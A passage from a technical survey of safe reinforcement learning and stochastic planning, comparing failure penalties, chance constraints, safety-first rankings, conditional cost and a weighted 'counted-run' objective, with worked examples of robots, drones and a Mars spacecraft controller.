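An unsafe action then earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, followed by the charge for ever. A safe action earns at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action is better if

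$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})-d\,\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}<\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad d>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty per step must exceed 0.11 if a violation occurs within 10 steps, 1.7 if it takes 100, and 151 if it takes 500. The penalty must grow with the delay because the agent discounts later violations more heavily.

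Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots, including a hopping leg and a humanoid. The agent learned a model of the robot's motion, planned ten steps ahead and used the formula to set the penalty. It collected rewards similar to or higher than those of methods without such a model, with far fewer violations. Violations still occurred during training, while the learned model was imperfect. Larger penalties reduced them further but slowed learning.

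Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for a single penalty applied at the moment of failure. They too assume a system without random disturbances and an upper limit on the time between losing control and failing. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal controller is then safe whenever safety is possible. It is also optimal for the original task, so a penalty far above the threshold does no harm in theory. They warn that in numerical work a very large penalty can hamper exploration or make the problem hard to solve accurately.

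In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls off the near edge. If the robot's discounting and the fall both have a time scale of 1, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4. If the fall takes three times as long, it must exceed 39. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. For the shelf, that means penalising the robot when it leaves the edge.

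The threshold also depends on how the designer rewards the task. In a second example, a satellite must reach a particular distance from the planet and stay there. If it earns a reward only for being at rest at that distance, any positive penalty for crashing or drifting away is enough. If it earns 1 per step for being near that distance at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because a satellite that is bound to fail can still collect rewards on its way past. A reward function that instead penalises high speed and thrust requires a failure penalty of 136. A shortcut in the reward function can thus greatly raise the necessary penalty, and the designer may not notice that the penalty is too low until the satellite crashes.

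### When some failures are unavoidable

The two theorems concern tasks in which the designer tolerates no failures and the controller can avoid them all. Massiani and colleagues use a two-action example to show that the result does not carry over to tasks where some failure is allowed. The system can stay and earn nothing, or leave, earn 1 and fail. With the allowance they chose, the best policy leaves with probability 0.1. With the penalty alone, the best policy is always to leave if the penalty is below 10 and never to leave if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of leaving scores the same, so a learning algorithm could settle on a policy that always fails. The tie at 11.67 in the earlier table has the same cause.

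In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics. An action is acceptable if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of a violation below a limit $p$. They assume that an unacceptable action leads to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, and note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$. Their formula for a sufficient penalty divides by $q\gamma^H-p$, which is negative. Dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the sketch doesn't yield a sufficient penalty.

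A fixed penalty for each failure may not enforce a limit on the failure rate, because the expected penalty rises only in proportion to that rate. If the rate must stay below 5%, an action that fails in 4.99% of runs is acceptable and one that fails in 5% is not. A penalty of 1,000 per failure separates the two by only 0.1, so the unacceptable action scores higher if its expected reward is greater by more than 0.1.

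A high charge can still make more runs safe when some failures are unavoidable. In the one-step example from Schmid and colleagues (2026), a free action always fails and an action that costs 1 succeeds half the time. The multiplier is 2 without a charge and 1 with a charge of 1. Any charge above 2 makes the controller always pick the costly action, which raises the share of safe runs from 25% to 50%. The other half still fail by chance, and raising the charge further has no effect.

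Penalising failure becomes a problem when further gains in safety get smaller and add more to the control cost. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make controllers worse at their task when no policy can rule out failure. The vehicle that Schmid and colleagues simulated in 2024 illustrates why. A large enough penalty would force it to use its safest policy, which was only about six percentage points safer than the 90% policy but had more than five times the control cost.

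### A spacecraft controller trained with penalties

Designers still use penalties for chance constraints, because a learning algorithm needs a single number to improve. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) train a controller for a 349-day flight from Earth to Mars. A conventional optimiser first computes the route that uses the least fuel. The controller then adds two corrections to each planned burn, one of which depends on how far the spacecraft has strayed from the route. At least 95% of flights must keep each engine burn below 0.76 km/s, and at least 95% must arrive within the region where Mars's gravity dominates.

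During training, the program simulates a large group of flights under each policy. For every limit, it calculates by how much each flight exceeds it, with a negative value for flights that stay within it. It then takes the 95th percentile of these values, $\hat q$, and subtracts a penalty of the form

$$w\,\max(\hat q,0)^{k}$$

from the reward, where $w$ is a weight and $k$ a chosen exponent. If at least 95% of the simulated flights stay within the limit, $\hat q$ is zero or negative and the penalty vanishes. The designer thus charges the policy for exceeding its allowance, and the failures within the allowance are free, as they are in the standard problem.

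A policy can still exceed the limit despite the penalty, as Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that part of the design work becomes choosing the weights. The Mars example uses weights of 40 per unit of fuel and 400 per unit by which a burn exceeds its limit, a ratio that the mission requirements don't set. With these weights, the best policy would exceed the limit if each unit of excess saved more than ten units of fuel.

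The fuel term is an upper percentile of fuel use across the simulated flights rather than the average. A few flights that fail after using little fuel would lower an average but hardly change the percentile. As a useful side effect, such failures barely improve the training objective.

### The right to give up

In planning problems with dead ends, even a finite penalty for failure can make a state from which the goal is still reachable worse than a dead end. Suppose a traveller incurs a penalty of $D=100$ on reaching a dead end. The only road onward from some town costs 10.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from the town is $10.1+0.9\times100=100.1$, which is more than the penalty for a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues show that raising $D$ doesn't remove the paradox, because such a state can be constructed for any value of $D$.

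They therefore let the traveller quit anywhere and pay $D$. The lowest expected cost $J(s)$ from state $s$ becomes

$$J(s)=\min\Bigl\{D,\;\min_a\Bigl[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\Bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ and $T(s,a,s')$ the probability that it leads to state $s'$. This is an ordinary planning problem with one extra action, quitting, which costs $D$. Standard algorithms solve it without further changes. It also makes giving up an official option, so $D$ should be no lower than what the operator really loses when a run fails.

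It is hard to tell from the failure penalty $D$ how often the resulting policy will succeed. In a small example by Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. At $D=4$, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner that breaks ties arbitrarily may return a policy with a success rate of either 50% or 100%.

### Maximising the probability of success first

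With an infinite charge, every policy that can fail has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost no longer ranks them. Kolobov and colleagues rank policies by their probability of success instead. Cost matters only between policies that share the highest achievable probability, $V_{\max}$, and only successful runs count towards it:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}^\pi[C_{\text{run}}\mid\text{success}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi=V_{\max}.$$

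Here $C_{\text{run}}$ is the cost of one run. Such rankings are called *lexicographic* because they work like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same.

In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) proposed the same ranking in the same year, with weaker assumptions. Kolobov and colleagues assume that cost grows without limit on any run that can no longer reach the goal. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that the success probability and the average cost of successful runs are finite for any fixed policy, even if some costs are negative, but the equations for finding the best policy require positive costs.

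In an example from the same paper, minimising expected cost selects an action that nearly always fails. The action has an immediate cost of $-1$ and an expected cost of $-0.9$, but it reaches the goal in only 5% of runs. The best alternative reaches the goal in 95% of runs at an expected cost of 1.1. If the dead end also adds a cost of 1 per step for ever, expected cost becomes infinite and useless for choosing a policy. The success-first ranking selects the 95% policy in both cases, with an average cost of 1.05 per successful run.

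Finding such a policy takes two stages. The computer first works out the highest probability of success, $P^*(s)$, from every state, and discards all actions that don't achieve it. It then changes the transition probabilities to those that apply if the run eventually succeeds:

$$T^*(s,a,s')=T(s,a,s')\,\frac{P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}.$$

For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a 90% chance of success and one with a 30% chance. The overall chance of success is 60%. Among runs that succeed, 75% pass through the better state and 25% through the worse one. Under these new probabilities, no run reaches a dead end, so the computer can minimise the expected cost in the usual way.

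A criterion from 2017 also maximises the probability of success first but treats failed runs differently. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes it under the name *minimum cost given maximum probability* (MCMP). It counts the cost of a failed run up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. With $C_{\text{stop}}$ for the cost up to that point, or up to the goal in a successful run, the criterion is

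$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}^\pi[C_{\text{stop}}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi=V_{\max},$$

and the quantity it minimises splits into

$$V_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi[C_{\text{run}}\mid\text{success}]+(1-V_{\max})\,\mathbb{E}^\pi[C_{\text{stop}}\mid\text{failure}].$$

If 90% is the highest achievable success rate, delivery policies A and B both qualify. Counting only successful runs favours A, at 20 units against 21. MCMP, which also counts failed runs, favours B, at 19.4 against 20, because B fails early and uses little battery when it does. An operator who has to pay for the battery used in failed runs may well prefer B. But MCMP still creates an incentive to fail early, although only among equally safe policies.

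B also wins under a finite charge, however large, so the finite charge approaches MCMP as $D$ grows. Kolobov and colleagues state instead that, above some finite threshold, the finite charge has the same optimal policies as their own infinite-charge ranking. In their proof sketch, they explain why a large charge enforces the highest probability of success, but they don't address the choice between equally safe policies, where A and B are a counterexample.

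The discrepancy need not appear in practice. In 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 produced policies that were optimal under both criteria. Solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster, and raising the penalty to 500 million changed the solution time by a factor of at most 1.5. Without routines that recognise most dead ends in advance, however, the solution time rose by orders of magnitude.

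### The price of the last fraction of safety

The main objection to safety-first rankings is that they discard efficient policies for negligible gains in safety. Suppose one policy succeeds in 99.000% of runs at a cost of 20 per run, and another in 99.001% at a cost of 200. Both safety-first criteria select the second. Over 100,000 runs, it achieves one more success on average and costs 18 million units more. This is absurd if a failure is a lost parcel, though some people would pay 18 million euros to prevent a death.

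The same figures show how large a finite charge may have to be. To make the safest policy optimal, $D$ must exceed

$$\max_{\pi:\,V^\pi<V_{\max}}\;\frac{C_{\text{safest}}-C^\pi}{V_{\max}-V^\pi},$$

where $C_{\text{safest}}$ is the lowest expected cost among the safest policies. For the four delivery routes this is 26.7, and for the pair above it is 18 million. Kolobov and colleagues find that a sufficient charge is typically easy to guess from the problem. That was true of their benchmarks, but it fails when two policies are almost equally safe. If a robot can adjust its speed continuously, there may be no sufficient charge at all, because the gain in safety can shrink to nothing near the maximum while the cost keeps rising.

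*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) reports a simulation in which a system had to reach a target, avoid obstacles and preferably stay near the centre of the map. The policy with the highest probability of success scored $-3509$ on closeness to the centre, where zero is best. A policy that accepted a lower probability of success to stay closer to the centre scored $-1367$. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much probability the second policy gave up, but a safety-first ranking would prefer the first policy however small the difference.

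A reply from utility theory keeps a strong preference for success but puts a limit on it. Freire and Delgado proposed such a criterion in 2017 under the name GUBS, for goals with utility-based semantics. It gives each run the score

$$u(C_{\text{run}})+K\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}],$$

where the utility $u$ falls as cost rises but stays between fixed bounds, $K$ is a bonus for success, and the last factor is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. The planner maximises the expected score. If $K$ is larger than the whole range of $u$, even the most expensive success beats the cheapest failure.

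Suppose $u=e^{-C_{\text{run}}/100}$, which lies between 0 and 1, and $K=10$. A run stuck in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so its utility is 0. The efficient policy, with 99.000% success and a cost of 20, then scores 10.71, while the policy with 99.001% success and a cost of 200 scores 10.03. If the efficient policy's success rate were only 80%, it would score 8.65 and rank below the other policy.

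With these settings, the expected score of a policy with success probability $V$ lies between $KV$ and $(K+1)V$. A policy therefore scores lower than a safer one, whatever their costs, if its success probability is less than $K/(K+1)$ of the safer policy's, or about 91% here. A finite charge doesn't guarantee this, because a route's cost can be high enough to outweigh any $D$. But the designer has to choose both $K$ and the shape of $u$, and few operators could say what either should be. If the designer also stops counting cost when a run fails, a failure after 5 units keeps a utility of 0.95, and failing early is again rewarded.

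### Safety first up to a threshold

A designer can also put safety first only in states where no policy can achieve the required probability of success. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker, while using little battery. In states from which some policy succeeds with probability at least $p$, their controller minimises expected cost while keeping its probability of success at $p$ or higher. In all other states, it maximises the probability of success and ignores cost.

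In an earlier example, bad luck left a robot with a 50% chance of arriving, and it gave up because the remaining trip would use too much battery. If 50% is the best it can do and $p$ is 60%, the rule of Pan and colleagues keeps it driving. They prefer this rule to minimising a weighted sum of cost and failures, which needs careful tuning and can produce policies that miss the requirement. When the requirement can be met, however, their cost still averages over failed runs, so low-cost failures keep their advantage.

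Ranked rules for self-driving cars extend the idea to more than two objectives. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), each rule has a measure of how badly a planned trajectory may break it, such as the expected violation, the worst case or a CVaR. The rule also has a threshold $\theta$, and only the excess counts:

$$\max\{\text{risk}-\theta,\;0\}.$$

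A trajectory may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a higher-priority rule. Two trajectories below a rule's threshold count as equally good on that rule, so the car doesn't sacrifice everything else to reduce an already tiny risk. This answers the objection to strict safety-first rankings, provided someone can defend the threshold.

Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions comes first, then keeping to the lane, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. If the car keeps its speed, the probability of a collision is 0.1%. If it brakes gently, the probability rises to 1%, because some pedestrians take the braking as an invitation to cross, but the impact would be slower. A hard stop or a one-metre swerve avoids a collision.

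If the permitted collision probability is 0.1%, the car should keep its speed, since that breaks none of the other rules. If the limit is stricter, it should stop or swerve, depending on how far it may deviate from its lane. If the top rule instead limits the worst-case impact speed to 14 m/s and the car must stay in its lane, gentle braking is best, even though it makes a collision ten times as likely. The three cases rank the rules in the same order and differ only in the risk measure and the thresholds.

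Wongpiromsarn notes that a chance-constrained problem is a rulebook with two levels, in which the upper level limits the probability of failure and the lower level sets a performance objective. If that objective is the expected cost of all runs, including failed ones, this is the standard chance-constrained problem, and the controller can still lower its expected cost by accepting low-cost failures within the limit.

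## Counting only the cost of safe trajectories

Low-cost failures can't lower a policy's average cost if the average includes only successful runs. In 2012, Teichteil-Königsbuch averaged cost this way, but only to choose among the safest policies. Two papers from 2026 let the designer set the required probability of success and then minimise the average cost of successful runs. Roche and colleagues argue that the operator of a firefighting drone wants to know how often drones fail and how fast the others arrive.

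### Conditional cost with a required success rate

The *conditional cost* of a policy is the expected cost of its successful runs. Roche and colleagues minimise it subject to a chance constraint:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[C\mid\text{success}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P^{\pi}(\text{success})\ge\alpha.$$

The objective is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[C\mid\text{success}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[C\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\bigr]}{P^{\pi}(\text{success})}.$$

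In the earlier counterexample, the planner now takes the safe route at any required success rate, because the gamble costs more when it succeeds.

For the robot that can go or stay, the conditional cost is 20 however often it sets out. Staying at the start no longer lowers the cost, but setting out doesn't lower it either. With a requirement of 60%, a robot that skips a third of its runs has the same conditional cost as one that never skips any, so the designer has to add a rule that breaks ties in favor of the safer policy.

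Roche and colleagues write that they know of no existing planner that targets this objective. However, *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) had already posed the same problem, with an upper limit on the probability of failure. Otsubo solves an approximation in which a run that arrives after $T$ steps counts as $1-\gamma^T$ of a failure. With $\gamma=0.999$, a success after 20 steps counts as about 2% of a failure. The approximation never understates the risk, and it becomes exact as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

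### The incentive to fail expensive runs

Leaving failures out of the average creates a new way to lower it. Suppose a share $V$ of runs succeed at an average cost of $m$. The controller now turns a share $p$ of all runs, which would have succeeded at cost $c$, into failures. The average cost of the remaining successes is

$$\frac{Vm-pc}{V-p}=m-\frac{p\,(c-m)}{V-p},$$

which is lower than $m$ whenever $c$ is above $m$. The controller therefore gains by failing runs that would succeed at an above-average cost, as long as its success rate stays at or above $\alpha$.

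In this invented example, a drone uses 10 units of battery to make a delivery on a calm day and 40 on a day with a headwind. The air is calm on 80% of days, and there is a headwind on the rest. If the drone doesn't deliver on a windy day, it hovers until its battery is empty, which uses 50 units. The required success rate is 80%.

| Policy | Completed deliveries | Average cost of all flights | Average cost of completed deliveries |
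|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver in any weather | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| Hover on windy days | 80% | 18 | 10 |

The standard problem selects the drone that delivers in any weather, because failing costs more than succeeding here. Conditional cost selects the drone that hovers, and would do so even if hovering used 500 units, because the cost of hovering doesn't affect the choice. A designer who switched to conditional cost to prevent deliberate failures would therefore cause failures that the standard problem avoids.

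A stricter requirement limits the gain. If every run can succeed, failing a share $1-\alpha$ of runs with cost $c$ lowers the conditional cost by

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(c-m)}{\alpha}.$$

For the drone, that is 6 units at 80%, 0.24 at 99% and 0.0024 at 99.99%. The optimal controller still uses the whole allowance, as it does in the standard problem when failures have a low cost.

The scores that Roche and colleagues' algorithm assigns to finished runs create the same incentive. A failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores $C-\Lambda$, where lower is better and $\Lambda$ is a parameter that the algorithm adjusts. A success that costs more than $\Lambda$ therefore scores worse than a failure. If the constraint is slack, $\Lambda$ settles at the average cost of successful runs, so any success with an above-average cost scores worse than a failure. Failing may also be easy, because their model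 treats a run as failed once it exceeds a fixed cost budget.

Unlike in the standard problem, the cost already incurred now matters for later decisions. Roche and colleagues prove this with a task that offers two actions. A careful attempt costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1. If it fails, the agent can try again. A quick attempt costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6, but if it fails, the agent reaches a dead end.

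Suppose the requirement is 64%. An agent that makes one careful attempt and then a quick one meets it exactly, at a conditional cost of 5.84. An agent that ignores its accumulated cost and chooses between the two actions with the same fixed probabilities at every attempt has a conditional cost of about 6.13. The careful attempt adds 5 to the total cost of any later success, so a later success improves the score by less, and the agent is less willing to incur further cost for safety. In general, the more cost a run has accumulated, the more risk the controller accepts.

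### Conditional and partial expectations in model checking

Researchers in *model checking*, who use algorithms to establish properties of system models, studied this objective under the name *conditional expectation*. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) is motivated by questions such as how long a program can run on average, given that it terminates. The paper maximises a reward instead of minimising a cost, so the incentive is to fail runs with a below-average reward.

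One of their examples shows how strong the incentive can be. Half of all runs, chosen at random, follow a branch that always reaches the goal with a reward of $r$. In the other half, the controller can finish at once with no reward, or play rounds that each add 1 to the reward but fail with probability 1/2. With $r = 10$, if the controller always finishes at once, every run succeeds and the average reward is 5. If it never stops playing, all the runs in the other half fail, and the average over successful runs is 10.

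The optimal policy is to finish after 12 successful rounds, which happens once in 4,096 attempts. This raises the average to just over 10 and the success rate to just over 50%. The controller gives up nearly half of all runs because their rewards would lower the average. The best number of rounds is $r+2$, so it depends on the reward in a branch that these runs can no longer enter. Similarly, whether the drone should complete a windy delivery depends on what deliveries cost on calm days.

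Piribauer and Baier (2019), in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, compare this with the *partial expectation*, in which a failed run counts as zero. For costs, it is

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[C\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\bigr]=P^{\pi}(\text{success})\times\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[C\mid\text{success}].$$

Minimising the partial expectation without a required success rate would be pointless, because a robot that never succeeds scores zero. Piribauer and Baier therefore also study a version that adds a fixed *bias* to the cost of every successful run. They prove that a policy's conditional expectation is below $\theta$ exactly when its partial expectation with a bias of $-\theta$ is below zero. Roche and colleagues' score of $C-\Lambda$ for a success and 0 for a failure has this form, with a bias of $-\Lambda$.

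When the aim is to maximise a reward, the partial expectation still gives the controller an incentive to succeed, whereas the conditional expectation may favour policies that rarely succeed. In an example by Piribauer and Baier, each round adds 1 to a total or subtracts 2, with equal probability, and the controller succeeds if it stops. It can wait until the total reaches $k$, which happens with probability $1/\Phi^k$, where $\Phi\approx1.618$ is the golden ratio. The partial expectation is highest at $k=2$, with a success rate of 38%. The conditional expectation is $k$, so waiting for a higher total always increases it, even though only 0.8% of runs succeed at $k=10$.

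A required success rate rules out such extremes, but the incentive to fail remains up to the permitted failure rate. Piribauer and Baier prove a general result that applies to costs entered as negative rewards. Once a run's accumulated cost is high enough, a policy that optimises the partial expectation uses only actions that minimise the probability of reaching the goal. They needed this result to compute good policies, but it also describes a controller that steers high-cost runs towards failure.

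Having to track accumulated cost also makes the problem hard to solve. Baier and colleagues prove that, even for models without loops, deciding whether the best conditional expectation exceeds a given value is *PSPACE-complete*. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Conditional probabilities are much easier. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, consider questions such as how likely a traveller is to reach the airport, given that the buses are late. They too turn the ratio into a difference, and check whether

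$$P(\text{arrive and late buses})-\theta\,P(\text{late buses})$$

can be positive. No accumulated cost enters this expression, and for models without loops the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

### Letting the optimiser choose which runs count

Schmid and colleagues look for an objective that ignores the cost of unsafe runs without giving the controller a reason to fail expensive ones. They give every run $h$ a weight $a(h)$ between 0 and 1, and use it in both the cost and the constraint:

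$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[a(h)\,C(h)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[a(h)\,\mathbf{1}[h\text{ safe}]\bigr]\ge\alpha.$$

The optimiser chooses the weights together with the policy. We call this the *counted-run objective*, where each run counts in proportion to its weight. Since no weight exceeds 1, the true probability of a safe run is at least $\alpha$.

Giving every run's cost a weight of 1 produces the standard problem, while giving safe runs a weight of 1 and unsafe runs a weight of 0 produces the partial expectation of cost with a required success rate. Schmid and colleagues reject the second weighting because a policy could then reduce its counted cost by making high-cost runs unsafe. They let the optimiser also give expensive safe runs a weight of 0, so the controller can remove the cost of those runs without making them fail.

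In the drone example, the optimiser counts only the calm days, which make up the required 80%. The score is $0.8\times10=8$ whether the drone delivers or hovers on windy days, so hovering no longer has an advantage.

### Which runs count

The price $\lambda$ determines which runs the optimiser counts. Adding the constraint to the objective at this price gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[a\,C]+\lambda\bigl(\alpha-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[a\,\mathbf{1}[\text{safe}]]\bigr)=\lambda\alpha+\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[a\,(C-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{safe}])\bigr].$$

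Each run's weight can be set separately, so the total is smallest when the weight is 1 where the last bracket is negative and 0 where it is positive. A run therefore counts if it is safe and costs less than $\lambda$. An unsafe run with a positive cost never counts. If a safe run costs exactly $\lambda$, every weight gives the same total.

Equations 9 and 10 in the paper give a different limit, $\lambda(1-\alpha)$. With $\lambda=20$ and $\alpha=0.6$, a safe run would have to cost less than 8 to count, rather than less than 20. The limits differ because the derivation also multiplies $\alpha$ by the weight. That would amount to requiring at least a share $\alpha$ of the *counted* runs to be safe, which the optimiser could satisfy at zero cost by counting no runs. The algorithm solves a later equation in which $\alpha$ is not multiplied by the weight. That equation gives the limit $\lambda$,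 so the error in the printed rule does not affect the computed policies.

With the correct rule, we can compare a finished run's scores under the three objectives at a given penalty. Lower scores are better, and the optimal penalty generally differs between objectives.

| Outcome | Standard problem | Conditional cost | Counted-run objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, cost below $\lambda$ | $C-\lambda$ | $C-\lambda$ | $C-\lambda$ |
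| Safe, cost above $\lambda$ | $C-\lambda$ | $C-\lambda$ | 0 |
| Unsafe | $C$ | 0 | 0 |

In the standard problem, a low-cost failure scores better than a higher-cost one. With conditional cost, any failure scores better than a safe run that costs more than $\lambda$. Under the counted-run objective, a safe run never scores worse than a failure, and the cost of a failure does not affect the score. This objective therefore has no failure-seeking incentive, by the definition used earlier.

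### The average of the best runs

If costs are positive, the counted safe runs add up to exactly $\alpha$ at the optimum. If they added up to more, the optimiser could reduce all the weights in proportion and lower the cost. The objective then equals

$$\alpha\times\text{average cost of the counted runs}.$$

For any policy, the best choice is to count the lowest-cost safe runs until their probabilities add up to $\alpha$. The count stops at cost $\lambda$. The counted-run objective therefore ranks policies by the average cost of these runs. With $\alpha=0.6$, only the lowest-cost safe runs with a total probability of 0.6 affect the ranking.

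CVaR, which averages the worst tail of a distribution, has a counterpart at the other end. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) defines CVaR for the total weight of a run and notes that the definition carries over to the opposite tail. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls the average over the best outcomes *optimistic CVaR*. If an unsafe run has an infinite cost, and $Q(t)$ is the cost that the cheapest share $t$ of runs does not exceed, the counted-run objective is $\alpha$ times

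$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}Q(t)\,dt.$$

Schmid and colleagues leave the connection to CVaR for future work. It matters to a designer because optimising the best outcomes leads to risk-seeking behaviour. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* recommends this behaviour for tasks such as the search for new matrix multiplication algorithms, where an occasional exceptional result is worth many poor ones, but few people would want it in a delivery service.

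Suppose there are two routes, and neither ever fails. The first always costs 12. The second costs 10 in 60% of runs and 100 in the rest, which averages 46. With $\alpha=0.6$, the counted runs cost 12 on the first route and 10 on the second, so the optimiser picks the second, although its average cost is nearly four times as high. The designer may have meant $\alpha$ only as a limit on failures, but here it also sets the share of runs whose cost is counted.

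The conditional cost is 12 for the steady route and 46 for the variable one, so minimising it selects the steady route. This changes if the controller can recognise an expensive run and make it fail before it ends. The variable route's conditional cost then drops to 10, the same as its counted average, but 40% of deliveries fail. Reaching a low conditional cost can therefore require real failures, while the counted-run objective reaches the same average by leaving out expensive successes.

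### Runs that have become too expensive

A safe finish improves the counted-run score by $\lambda-C$, so it adds less when the run has already accumulated more cost. Suppose $\lambda=20$ and a robot can choose between two last moves. The careful move uses 4 units of battery and is safe with probability 0.95, while the quick move uses 1 unit and is safe with probability 0.5. If the robot has used no battery so far, the careful move improves the expected score by $0.95\times16=15.2$ and the quick one by $0.5\times19=9.5$. If it has already used 15 units, the improvements are $0.95\times1=0.95$ and $0.5\times4=2$, so the robot chooses the quick move and accepts a 50% risk of failure to save three units.

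Once the robot has used 20 units, the run can no longer count, because costs are never negative. Reaching the customer and driving into the unsafe area then give the same score. As Schmid and colleagues point out, a policy can keep such runs safe without affecting the objective, but a policy that drives the robot into the unsafe area is equally optimal. The policy the designer gets may depend on the order in which the software lists the actions.

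In the standard problem, the controller still has a cost to reduce after a violation. Under the counted-run objective, once a run's cost grows too high, the controller has no incentive to reduce it or to stay safe. This might be tolerable for a robot carrying parcels, but not for an aircraft that has burned more fuel than $\lambda$ and still has passengers on board.

### Two optimal policies with different safety

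Schmid and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with the earlier one-step example, in which the free action always fails, the costly one is safe half the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.25.

| | Costly action in half of runs | Costly action always |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs | 25% | 50% |
| Weight of each safe run | 1 | 1/2 |
| Counted safe runs | 25% | 25% |
| Counted-run objective | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected cost of all runs | 0.5 | 1 |

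The standard problem allows only the first policy in the table. Under the counted-run objective, both policies and every policy in between are optimal. In this example, the new objective no longer favours deliberate failure but still permits it.

The example also confirms the limit for counting a run. Every safe run has cost 1, so no run counts if $\lambda$ is below 1, and all safe runs count if it is above 1. A weight of 1/2 can be optimal only at $\lambda=1$. The printed limit would be 0.75 at that value of $\lambda$, so no run would count and the policy would miss the requirement.

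To select the safest of the optimal policies, Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation. With $c^*$ for the lowest value of the counted-run objective, it reads

$$\max_{\pi,\,a}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[a\,\mathbf{1}[\text{safe}]\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[a\,C]=c^*.$$

As printed, this maximises *counted* safety, which is 25% for both policies in the table, so it can't separate them. It can't separate optimal solutions in any other problem where $c^*$ is positive either, because they all have the same counted safety, $\alpha$. If one had counted safety above $\alpha$, scaling down its weights until counted safety was exactly $\alpha$ would bring the cost below $c^*$, which is impossible because $c^*$ is the minimum.

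A tie-break that works has to maximise the actual probability of a safe run:

$$\max_{\pi,\,a}\;P^{\pi}(\text{safe})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[a\,C]=c^*,\quad\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[a\,\mathbf{1}[\text{safe}]\bigr]\ge\alpha.$$

In the example, counting only the cost of safe trajectories selects the policy that always takes the costly action and is safe in 50% of runs. It also makes always setting out the robot's only solution in the go-or-stay problem, and it makes the drone deliver on windy days.

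Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity in simulations with more than a few time steps. They explain that even from an unfavourable state, random disturbances may still lead to a safe, low-cost finish, so the controller has a reason to prefer some actions over others. This argument holds while a run's accumulated cost is below $\lambda$. After that, no disturbance can bring the cost back down, and the actions are exactly tied. The importance of these ties depends on how many runs reach $\lambda$, so a designer should count those runs in simulation.

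A simpler remedy is to subtract a small bonus $\varepsilon$ from the score of every safe run, whether it counts or not. The counted-run objective then rises by at most $\varepsilon(1-\alpha)$ above its minimum, and a robot that has used more than $\lambda$ still has a reason to avoid the unsafe area. But with either the bonus or the exact tie-break, the robot would from that point on use any amount of battery for a tiny gain in safety, as under the safety-first rankings. An operator who wants to prevent this needs a separate limit on the battery used in a single run.

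## Computing safe-only policies and what the experiments found

A controller that solves the standard problem needs one bit of memory to record whether the run has been safe so far. A controller that minimises the conditional cost or the counted-run objective also needs a running total of the run's cost. Roche et al. and Schmid et al. both published algorithms for this in 2026 and tested them in simulation.

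### Why the controller has to remember its cost

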